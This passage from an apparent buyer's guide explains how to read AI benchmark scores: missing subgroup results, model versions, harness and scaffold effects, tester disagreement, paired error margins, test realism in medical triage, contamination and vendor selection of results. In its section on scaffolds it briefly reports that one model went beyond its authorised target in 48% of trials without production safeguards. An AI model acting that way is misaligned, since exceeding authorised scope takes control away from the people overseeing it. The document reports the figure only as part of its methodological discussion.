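Model D has the higher average, but Model C does better in both rows where the hospital can compare them. D's average is higher only because it leaves out Spanish, which is C's worst result and may be D's as well. To match C's average across all three rows, D would have to catch 73% of the urgent messages in Spanish, and the table has no Spanish result for D.

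A minimum standard doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the hospital requires 85% for every group of patients, Model C fails on Spanish. Model D has no failing score, so a hospital that rejects models only for failing scores would drop C and keep D, even though D's missing result could be as bad. It is safer to treat an empty cell as a requirement that the model has not yet met. The cell stays empty, because a zero would be as much a guess as any other number. D stays on the list, but the hospital doesn't buy it until someone supplies the figure.

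The quickest way to get the figure is to ask the vendor in writing whether anyone has tested the product on urgent messages in Spanish, on how many messages, and with what result. Vendors tend to answer broad questions about performance across languages with marketing, as the US agencies that send out the AI FactSheet have found. The vendor may have a result that it will share in confidence. It may also not know, particularly if it built its product on another company's model, in which case the hospital should ask the vendor to put the question to the developer. A reply that nobody has run the test is still useful, because the hospital then knows which test it has to arrange before it signs.

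## Checking which system was tested and whether two scores can be compared

A rival's model may be the better choice even if the vendor reports a score a few points higher. The score may come from a different version of the product, the testers may have run the two models under different conditions, or the gap may be due to chance. It makes sense to check these in that order, because an error margin is no help if the testers used a version that isn't on offer.

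### One name, several systems

A vendor who writes that its product runs on Llama 3.2 has not said which model it uses. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announced four sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The two smaller models handle only text and fit on a phone, while the two larger ones also take images. The release included base models and versions trained to follow instructions. The name GPT-6.2 also covers more than one model. OpenAI sells Sol, a model for everyday work, alongside Astra, so a score for "GPT-6.2" could belong to either.

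Developers also update models without renaming them. One record in Every Eval Ever is for "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", where the date identifies the version. Reuel and colleagues explain that Evaluation Cards files that result under GPT-4o and keeps the date as a separate detail. It also files compressed copies of a model under the original's name. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but can reduce its accuracy somewhat. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers may well be using a compressed copy.

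Reports can easily omit the effort setting in the same way. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a score of 66% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 under the plain name GPT-5, although that model can run at several levels of effort. A data table from Epoch AI is more specific, with one column for the name readers see, such as GLM-5.2, and another for the exact version, "glm-5.2_max", whose ending apparently marks the effort setting.

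A model may be tested with different safeguards or a different scaffold from those a customer will use. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of trials on difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 0% for Astra. But OpenAI tested Sol without its production safeguards, so 48% is not the rate customers would have seen. OpenAI also reports that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times faster than customers were used to with Sol. OpenAI had updated Codex, its own scaffold, at the same time, so a buyer who runs Astra in other software may not get the same gain.

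A hospital can compare the tested system with the one on offer line by line. In this invented example, the vendor has quoted a genuine score for a model that its product does use:

| | System in the published test | System on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and size | Model E, large | Model E, large |
| Version | March | September |
| Effort setting | High | Medium |
| Safeguards | Off | On |
| Scaffold | The developer's | The vendor's |
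| Host | The developer | A cloud company |

Only the first row matches. The score shows that Model E can do the task under some conditions, but it's weak evidence about the product. The hospital should ask for a result from the September version at medium effort, or run its own test of that version.

To fill in the right-hand column, the hospital can ask the vendor for the settings and the exact model identifier its software sends with each request. It should also ask whether another model ever answers instead, as happened when Anthropic's filters passed some prompts to a weaker model. The answers are accurate only until the vendor changes something, so the contract should require notice of changes.

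### How test conditions move a score

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. They differed by about 15 points because the testers had used different harnesses, and Batzner and colleagues use the case to show how much a harness can affect a score. A harness can mark a multiple-choice question by reading the letter that the model writes, or by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability. A model can do well under one method and badly under the other. LLaMA 65B is long obsolete, but testers still have to make this choice.

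Smaller changes matter too. *The Trust Paradox* cites work by Alzahrani and colleagues in which merely reordering the answer options changed how models ranked.

A model that behaves identically in two tests can still get different scores if the scoring rules differ. Perplexity is a common measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Engineers often use it to check how much a model has lost through compression. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B with two programs. The total prediction error was the same in both, but one program divided it by the number of tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) and got 5.5, while the other divided it by the number of words and got 8.8. A hospital that compared a compressed copy's 8.8 with the original's 5.5 would conclude that compression had seriously damaged the model, when it might have done no harm.

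Testers also adapt benchmarks without changing the name much. Artificial Analysis has its own version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. In the current edition, work that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. *MATH-500 Benchmark*, which lists all of Artificial Analysis' tests, has entries for both Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 computing tasks, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 harder ones. A buyer comparing two Terminal-Bench scores therefore needs the version number for each.

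GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). The difference is 71 of the 500 problems, far too many to be luck. Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up are the likely cause, but this is hard to confirm because settings are missing.

The 98.9% is itself puzzling, because Artificial Analysis lists 99.4% for "GPT-5 (High)". When Reuel and colleagues compare testers, they average each tester's results across a model's variants. The 98.9% may therefore be an average over effort settings, in which case it isn't the score of any single system a buyer could use.

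#### Scaffolds

For tasks with many steps, the scaffold can matter as much as the model. Batzner and colleagues looked at results from CocoaBench, a benchmark for agents, in which GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy in two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but cost less and was faster on average in Codex. A buyer who saw only the accuracy would have missed these differences.

On another agent benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, the team compared Claude Code with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Code was cheaper for both Anthropic models tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. So a buyer can't correct for an unfamiliar scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, because the right correction depends on the model.

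#### 70.3% or 100%

GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 depended on the set-up used to test it. In November 2026, the model scored 100%, but only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to a figure from the organisers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

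The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. In a puzzle that takes many moves, a model with only its notes may have to work out the same rules again. That would explain why the earlier GPT-6 Astra run was also cheaper with the adapted set-up, at $19,000 against $26,000, while the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

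EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra's two scores also came from runs at different effort levels, with the 62.7% at maximum effort and the 99.9% at high effort, a lower setting. More effort usually helps, so this difference probably doesn't explain why the first score is lower. Readers can check, because The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published results for every effort level it ran.

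With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. With the adapted harness, it gained only 0.1 points, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%. Someone who compared the new model's score with the standard harness to the old model's score with the adapted one would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had made the model much worse.

A buyer should use the score from the set-up that more closely matches the product. If a bank wants an agent that works through a loan file in many steps, and the vendor's software preserves the model's reasoning between steps, the adapted set-up is the closer match. If the software starts each step afresh with a page of notes, the standard set-up is closer. For a hospital that wants to sort single messages, the difference hardly matters, because the model handles each message in one step.

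#### Repeating the same test

Scores can differ even when two testers use the same harness. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's harness, and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. On the WikiFact benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched, and the team attributed the mismatches to randomness in how the models choose words.

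Other mismatches had causes unrelated to the models' ability. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia wrote answers and scored low but above zero. On a benchmark about matching product listings, the two runs followed the same recipe but had no questions in common. The software that prepares the data had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe picked out different examples. The researchers needed item-level results to find these causes, because two averages would have shown only that the scores differed.

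### How often testers disagree

Reuel and colleagues use the same data to give two figures, 7.2% and 51.9%, for how often testers disagree about the same model. They count a disagreement when two scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points on a test marked out of 100.

The 7.2% is a share of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs for which more than one party had reported a result. For about 65 of those pairs, the reported results disagreed on at least one measure.

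The 51.9% is a share of measures, not of pairs. At least two organisations had given a score for 181 measures, and the scores disagreed on 94 of them.

The paper doesn't explain why 900 pairs yield only 181 comparisons. Probably many testers reported the same benchmark with different measures, such as accuracy and perplexity, so their scores couldn't be compared. If so, the 7.2% counts those pairs as agreements, although nobody could have found a disagreement in them, and the higher figure is more useful to a buyer who has two scores on the same measure. That figure may be somewhat too high, since a single pair can contribute several disagreements. Counting each pair once would still give at least 36%, because 65 pairs had a disagreement and at most 181 pairs could be compared.

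Neither figure measures how many published scores are wrong. Both come mostly from popular tests, and 181 is a small number. The five-point rule also ignores how many questions a test has. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so a difference of two correct answers counts as a disagreement. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 questions, two scores could differ by 500 questions and still count as agreeing.

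#### The case of Llama 3.2

Some of the scores that seem to disagree may be for different models. Llama 3.2, for example, is four models of different sizes. The largest gap that Reuel and colleagues describe is for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact, a group that helps to build tests, reported 61.8%. They present these as scores for the same model, but a difference in size alone could produce a gap like this.

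Two websites republish Artificial Analysis' MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2 models of different sizes. LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* lists 34.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and Design for Online's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 90B (Vision)* lists 67.1% for the 90-billion-parameter one. The scores differ by 32 points even though both come from the same tester. Arcadia Impact's 61.8% is close to the larger model's score and far above the smaller model's.

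Hugging Face's MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% is consistent with the small Llama 3.2 models. Roucher's *Llama 3-2 release* lists 2.26 for the 1-billion-parameter base model and 16.57 for the 3-billion one. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. Because 2.26 is far below that, the list seems to use rescaled scores in which guessing counts as zero, as Hugging Face's leaderboard did. Without rescaling, the two scores would be about 12% and 25%. The 20.9% lies between them and could be an average of several small models.

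The gap could also come from the test harness. The Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard* says that Arcadia Impact helped to develop Inspect Evals, a collection of tests with its own software, so the two organisations may well have used different harnesses. Changing the harness moved LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points, but the gap here is 41 points. Most of it probably comes from merging models of different sizes, and differences in training and harness probably account for some of the rest.

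The project's software correctly identified 98.3% of a random sample of 200 model names, so such mergers may be rare in the database overall. They could still be common among the largest disagreements, because combining results from two different models can create a large gap between scores. Evaluation Cards keeps the original model name in each record, so a buyer who finds a surprising gap can check that name first.

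### Could the gap be luck?

Suppose the hospital has confirmed that two scores belong to the right systems and that one tester tested both systems in the same way. In this invented example, models A and B answered the same 200 questions. A got 172 right (86%) and B got 166 right (83%). The tester could have asked many other questions, and a different sample might have suited B better.

If the hospital has only the two averages, it has to treat them as if the models had sat separate tests. For each model, it multiplies the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones and divides by the number of questions. It then adds the two results, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96, which gives the usual 95% margin:

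1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 200 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 200) = 0.071

A is therefore ahead by 3 points, give or take 7.1. The data are compatible with anything from A being 10 points better to B being 4 points better.

But the models sat the same test, and item-level results show where they differed:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 156 | 16 |
| A wrong | 10 | 18 |

On 174 of the questions, both models were right or both were wrong. Those questions were equally easy or hard for A and B, so they can't show which is better. Only the other 26 can. A won 16 of these and B won 10, which is a lead of 6. The margin is now:

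1.96 × √(26 − 6² / 200) / 200 = 0.050

The lead is still 3 points, but the margin of error has shrunk from 7.1 to 5.0 points with no additional questions. That is still too wide to call A better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would happen about one time in three.

The same averages could have led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose A had answered correctly every question that B did, plus six more. The scores would still be 86% and 83%, but the margin of error would be only 2.4 points, and luck would produce a six-to-nil split only about one time in 32. The hospital would then have fairly good evidence that A is better. Because the averages are the same in both situations, the hospital needs the item-level results to tell them apart.

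A tester that can't publish its questions, perhaps because they contain patients' messages, could still publish the four counts in the table. The counts reveal nothing about any patient and are enough to calculate the paired margin.

The hospital could also narrow the margin to 3 points by using a larger test. It would need about 1,100 questions with only the averages, or about 550 with paired results if the models disagreed as often as they do here.

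These margins can be too narrow. If the 200 questions came from only 40 patients, the answers would be related, and the test would contain less information than its size suggests. A margin for sensitivity has to be calculated from the urgent messages alone, which might be only 20 of the 200. The top score on a long leaderboard also probably reflects some luck, because the highest of many scores tends to be one that chance has raised. None of these margins account for a mistake in the harness or a test that doesn't resemble the job.

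When two models score this closely, the hospital can treat them as tied on accuracy and choose based on another requirement, such as cost or data protection. This is often more useful than trying to measure accuracy more precisely.

### One protocol, the best set-up or full disclosure

There are three common proposals for making scores easier to compare. Testers could put every model through the same procedure, let each developer use the set-up that suits its model best, or use whatever procedure they like and publish the settings in full.

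A common protocol is best for ranking models. If every model gets the same tools, prompts and memory, no company gains an advantage by tuning its own more carefully. A common protocol also lets a buyer compare one developer's models over time, as with the 7.6-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Testing every model the same way can still be unfair if the protocol switches off a feature that customers would leave on, because the scores can then understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's low original scores surprised OpenAI because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. With the official harness, no leading model had got past the first level of one of the puzzle games, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning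 and condense long conversations.

This argument is reasonable, although OpenAI gains from it. A buyer wants to know how the product will work, and a product would normally use such features. But the argument doesn't justify comparing Sol's score in OpenAI's set-up with a rival's score in the standard one, since the rival might improve just as much with its own set-up.

When each developer chooses the set-up, the score shows roughly how well a model can do when experts configure it. This helps a buyer judge whether the model could meet a minimum standard. If the model misses the standard even then, the buyer can probably drop it. If it passes, the buyer has to check that the vendor uses the same set-up and can afford to keep using it. Comparing two such scores means comparing each model together with its set-up, so the weaker model may have the higher score.

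Disclosing every setting doesn't by itself make two scores comparable. If both LLaMA 65B results had come with complete settings, readers would have known straight away not to compare 63.7 with 48.8, but they still wouldn't have known how the model compared with a rival under the same harness. A common reporting format such as Every Eval Ever records what testers did but, unlike a common test protocol, doesn't require them to run tests the same way. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format can reveal a discrepancy without always identifying the cause, because some details of how a model was running may never be recorded.

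Disclosing the test settings works for almost any test, including those that already exist. It doesn't require testers to agree on a single harness, which would be difficult because many are in use and a medical quiz needs a different procedure from a coding agent. It also takes little work, since the tester already knows the settings. Without disclosure, a buyer can't tell whether testers followed a common protocol, or whether a developer's best set-up resembles the product.

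A hospital drawing up a shortlist should rely mainly on scores from a common protocol. To decide whether a shortlisted model is good enough, it should look for results from a set-up close to the vendor's. It should give little weight to any score reported without its settings, unless the gap between the models is very large.

ARC Prize's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra serves both purposes well. ARC Prize published scores from both the common protocol and the adapted set-up, explained how they differed and gave the cost of each. The two runs cost about $45,000 in total for one model on one benchmark, so testers with smaller budgets will usually have to choose one set-up.

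## Judging whether a test resembles the intended use

Two scores can be comparable even when the test bears little resemblance to the intended use. Suppose a vendor shows the hospital that its model scored 90% on a benchmark of patient messages, and the hospital concludes that the model will catch nine in ten of its own urgent messages. That conclusion assumes that the test messages, the people who wrote them and the language they used resemble the hospital's. It also assumes that patients and nurses will use the system roughly as the testers did, and that the model did not see the questions during training. Because the 90% is an average, the hospital is also assuming that the model will perform about as well on similar messages day after day.

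Any of these can fail while the others hold. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations raised by their measured accuracy. The testers had measured accuracy against experts' answers, which is normally a respectable method.

### The tasks

Few benchmarks contain whole pieces of real work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain request. Exam-style questions and similar stand-ins appeared in 36.9%. Another 40.7% used tasks that researchers had made up, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. (A benchmark can mix several kinds.)

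A test can differ from the intended use in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, the mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle the awkward figures in a loan file.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and anything after 2024.

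A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a definition that experts dispute, as with "harmlessness". Psychologists check whether a test measures the ability it is named for by seeing whether its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of that ability, and not with those of tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a version of this check to 56 AI benchmarks. A buyer can more simply read ten of a benchmark's questions and ask whether anyone in the organisation ever has to answer similar ones.

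A model that handles one part of a medical case well may handle another part badly. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider. A hospital choosing a model to sort patient messages needs the second skill more, because a short message rarely contains enough information for a final diagnosis.

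The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported in its launch post for Claude Fable 5.2. The projects include no nursing or benefits work, so the score doesn't predict how well an agent would work for a hospital or a city. But it is much lower than leading models' scores on exam questions.

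### The people

A chatbot may be able to answer a question correctly and still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026; Andrew Bean also led the benchmark review). Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions someone in each situation should consider.

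The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a response and named the medical conditions they based it on.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
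|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

For a hospital, the right-hand column matters more than the often-quoted fall from 94.9% to 34.5%, because a patient can go to the right place without knowing what is wrong. The fall in that column is much smaller, partly because the chatbots weren't very good at choosing the right place to begin with. For Llama 3, one of the three chatbots, the difference between the chatbot alone and the people using it could have been due to chance.

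In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. Participants had left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the rest never came up. Participants then identified a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. The chatbots typically suggested two or more conditions, most of them wrong, and participants were not good at choosing between them. More medical knowledge could have raised the chatbots' 95% by at most five percentage points, so it would not have closed the gap between that score and the participants' results.

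Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. The researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right response either every time or never.

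The trial took place between August and October 2024, and its models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are out of date. Newer models may be better at eliciting details that a patient has not mentioned. The participants were also not ill, and real fear might make people more or less careful.

Users with some training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Students rarely know the diseases tested, and in one case nobody in the control group got the answer. But the Oxford team cites an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. A hospital whose nurses will read the system's output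 therefore needs a test with nurses.

### Language and place

A score in English is weak evidence of how a model will perform in Spanish. Wording within one language matters too, as the colloquialisms in the Medicaid messages showed. The user's location can matter as much as the language. In one conversation in the Oxford trial, a chatbot gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and recommended "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. A benchmark of questions about symptoms can't reveal that mistake. A city using a model to explain benefits rules has the same problem, because the model may explain another country's rules in flawless Dutch.

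### How the case reaches the model

Most medical benchmarks supply a neat summary of the patient's story. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such tests skip the hardest part. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases. Much of the diagnostic work is therefore in getting the patient's story, which these benchmarks don't measure.

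Microsoft designed a test to deal with part of this problem. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with little information and has to ask questions and order medical tests, revising its diagnosis as answers arrive. Dominic King, who leads the company's health unit, told Reuters why: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, Reuters, published by KSL, 2026).

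EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results published in *Science* in October. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

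The emergency cases are the better guide for most hospitals, and on them the system's lead shrinks from 47 points to 33, which is still very large. But the physicians worked individually, with no specialist teams to consult, and the cases were simulations in which no patient forgot a symptom or misunderstood a question. The Oxford trial found that simulated patients can hide those failures, so the result is strong evidence that the system can work through a case but weaker evidence that it can interview a patient. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

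Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases. The model matched and often beat doctors at several points between a patient's arrival and admission. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to its press release. He pointed out that the model had given second opinions on diagnoses and had not made decisions in real time or managed anyone's care. A test on real cases is still unrealistic if the model's role in it differs from its role in the intended use.

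Small details of a case can also change the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, on written cases. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. When the case mentioned relatives or friends playing down the symptoms, as real patients' messages sometimes do, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

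However, an unrealistic test can also make a system look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that study with five newer models and 17 scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages written the way patients write. The gain is modest, and researchers wrote the messages, so the result doesn't settle how the models would do with the public. Still, a buyer can't correct for artificial tests just by subtracting a few points from every score.

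Models can also mishandle cases that unfold over several messages. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage conversations, many of them generated from emergency department records. The models held on to the patient's opening complaint and failed to take proper account of later information. A hospital whose patients correct their earlier messages would want a test that includes such corrections.

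### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions. Bean and colleagues warn that it is likely even when developers act in good faith, because models are trained on huge amounts of text from the web, where popular benchmarks appear widely. They cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models scored significantly lower on them, probably because they had been trained on the originals.

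Scores can also become inflated gradually, without any leak of the test questions. If developers spend years improving their models' scores on one benchmark, they end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular, and scores rise faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

Developers don't adequately disclose how much their training data overlaps with tests, so a buyer has to rely on how the testers guarded their questions. New questions are safest, which is why the Oxford team wrote new scenarios. Their result also shows that preventing leaks doesn't solve the other problems. The chatbots could not have memorised the scenarios and did very well on them when tested alone, but people who used the chatbots still got little benefit.

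Buyers cannot judge whether a test resembles the job if its questions are secret. One compromise is to publish a sample. Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark from Google researchers with questions that are easy for people, made about 20% of them public. For private medical questions, a buyer should at least ask for a few examples and a description of how the testers chose the others.

### Right on average and right every time

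Most published scores come from one attempt at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how models perform when they have to be right repeatedly. It tested 18 models several times on each of 544 questions, which come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

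The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model got credit only for being right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet these models could solve every group of questions at least some of the time.

Independent errors would account for most of the drop. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The measured average is only slightly lower, so the best models' errors seem to be scattered over many questions. If the models had always failed the same few questions, the consistent score would have stayed close to 97%.

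The questions are not a fair sample of simple work, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of five models had failed. Seeing things in pictures was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the result matters less to a hospital that sorts typed messages than to a bank that reads scanned documents.

Whether consistency matters depends on the job. If the model reads each message once, its average accuracy determines how many urgent ones it misses over a year. An agent that has to complete 20 steps in a loan file, with a 97% chance of success at each step and no way to correct mistakes, will finish only about 54% of files without an error (0.97²⁰).

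Consistency also determines what the hospital can do about the errors. Suppose two hypothetical models, F and G, each miss 10% of urgent messages. F always misses the same kind, such as messages about medication for children, while G's misses are random. If the hospital knows about F's weakness, it can send all messages about children's medication straight to a nurse. That wouldn't help with G, but the hospital could run G twice and have a nurse read anything that either run flags. If G's errors are independent between runs, the misses would fall from 10% to 1%, though false alarms would increase. Running F twice wouldn't help, because it would miss the same messages both times. Since both models have the same average, the hospital needs results from repeated tries to know which remedy will work.

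### What general scores can predict

Some jobs have no published test. General scores are better than nothing for these, because reading carefully, following instructions and noticing what matters are useful in almost any work. A model that does these things badly on a benchmark will probably do them badly in a hospital too.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on both Artificial Analysis' general index (65 to about 57) and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% by Anthropic's figures. But nobody could have predicted from the general index scores that Claude Fable 5.2 would complete twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra, or that both would fail at most of them.

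A more ambitious approach is to work out why a model succeeds or fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, replaces the single average with a profile of abilities. The method uses 18 scales, each with a written guide for rating a question's demands. *Scales++* (2025), by another team, used the method to choose smaller test sets. It lists scales such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, knowledge of applied science and knowing what one doesn't know. A language model rates every question from 0 to 5 on each scale. Comparing these ratings with the questions a model got right gives its ability on each scale.

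The hospital can then use the same guides to rate a task that no benchmark contains. Handling a message that mentions dizziness in the middle of a complaint about parking might take little medical knowledge but a lot of skill at picking out relevant information. If a model's profile is weak in that skill, the hospital can expect it to have trouble with such messages before running any test. Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor built on these ratings works well on new questions, including those from unseen benchmarks. They also say that ordinary benchmark averages have been limited predictors of success on an individual task, so their findings support critics of general scores as much as defenders.

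The Oxford trial is the strongest evidence on the other side, since exam scores on the same medical topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots. The two findings are compatible, because ability profiles predict whether a model can handle a given text, and participants often failed by giving the model the wrong text or ignoring its answer. General scores should be most useful when a model works alone on complete documents, as when checking invoices against orders. They are least useful when the outcome depends on what people type and what they do next. Message sorting is somewhere in between, because patients write the messages but don't have to interpret the result.

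### What a report has to answer

A reader can judge the fit between a test and a job only if the report describes the test in enough detail. The Oxford trial answers the main questions in a few pages:

| Question | The Oxford trial's answer |
|---|---|
| What did the system have to do? | Help someone choose one of five levels of care and name relevant conditions |
| Where did the cases come from? | Doctors wrote ten, all about common conditions |
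| Who used the system? | UK adults, in groups that reflected the national population |
| In which language and country? | English, with UK health services as the options |
| How did the information reach the system? | In the participants' own words, and separately as a full written case |
| Could the model have seen the questions? | No, the scenarios were new |
| Did the testers repeat each case? | Yes, 60 times per model when testing the chatbots alone |
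| What was the comparison? | People using whatever they would normally use at home |
| Which way did the errors go? | People tended to underestimate how urgent the case was |

The hospital can add a third column for its own use. Its patients write in Spanish as well as English, some of them have rare conditions, and a nurse will see the output before any patient does. Where the columns differ, someone has to decide whether the difference could change the result, and in which direction. A clinician can often do this without technical help. The hospital's own test should include the differences that might matter and that no published result covers.

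## Weighing who ran the test and who chose what to report

An accurate score from a fair test that suits the hospital's use can still mislead if the vendor chose to report it and leave out others. Most people who publish results have something to gain from them, so the hospital needs to know who ran each test and what else they could have reported.

### How a true score can mislead

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each beats the other on five of ten benchmarks. If each vendor publishes accurate scores, but only for the five benchmarks its model won, a hospital receives two tables, each showing the sender's model ahead on every test.

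A vendor can also choose which models to compare its own with. Ranking first out of four is weak evidence if the vendor picked the other three, especially if one of them is last year's version. The hospital can spot this by checking whether the table includes the other models on its shortlist.

Private attempts are harder to spot, because nothing in the table looks missing. In this invented example, a vendor has ten versions of a model, and each catches 80% of urgent messages. The vendor tests each version on a different set of 20 urgent messages and publishes only the best result. On average, a version will catch 16 of its 20. The chance that it gets lucky and catches at least 19 is:

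20 × 0.8¹⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁰ = 0.069

That is about 7% for one version. The chance that at least one of the ten does it is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.069)¹⁰ = 0.51

So the vendor has about an even chance of being able to advertise a sensitivity of 95% or more. On average, the best of the ten versions catches 18.5 messages, or 93%. If a rival's model has a true sensitivity of 85%, and the rival tests it once and publishes the result whatever it is, the published score will average 85%. On average, the hospital will then see the vendor's model score about eight points higher, even though it is the worse model.

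A larger test reduces the problem. With 2,000 urgent messages per version, the best score among the ten would average about 81.4%. Retesting the winner on new messages removes the problem, because its expected score is then 80%.

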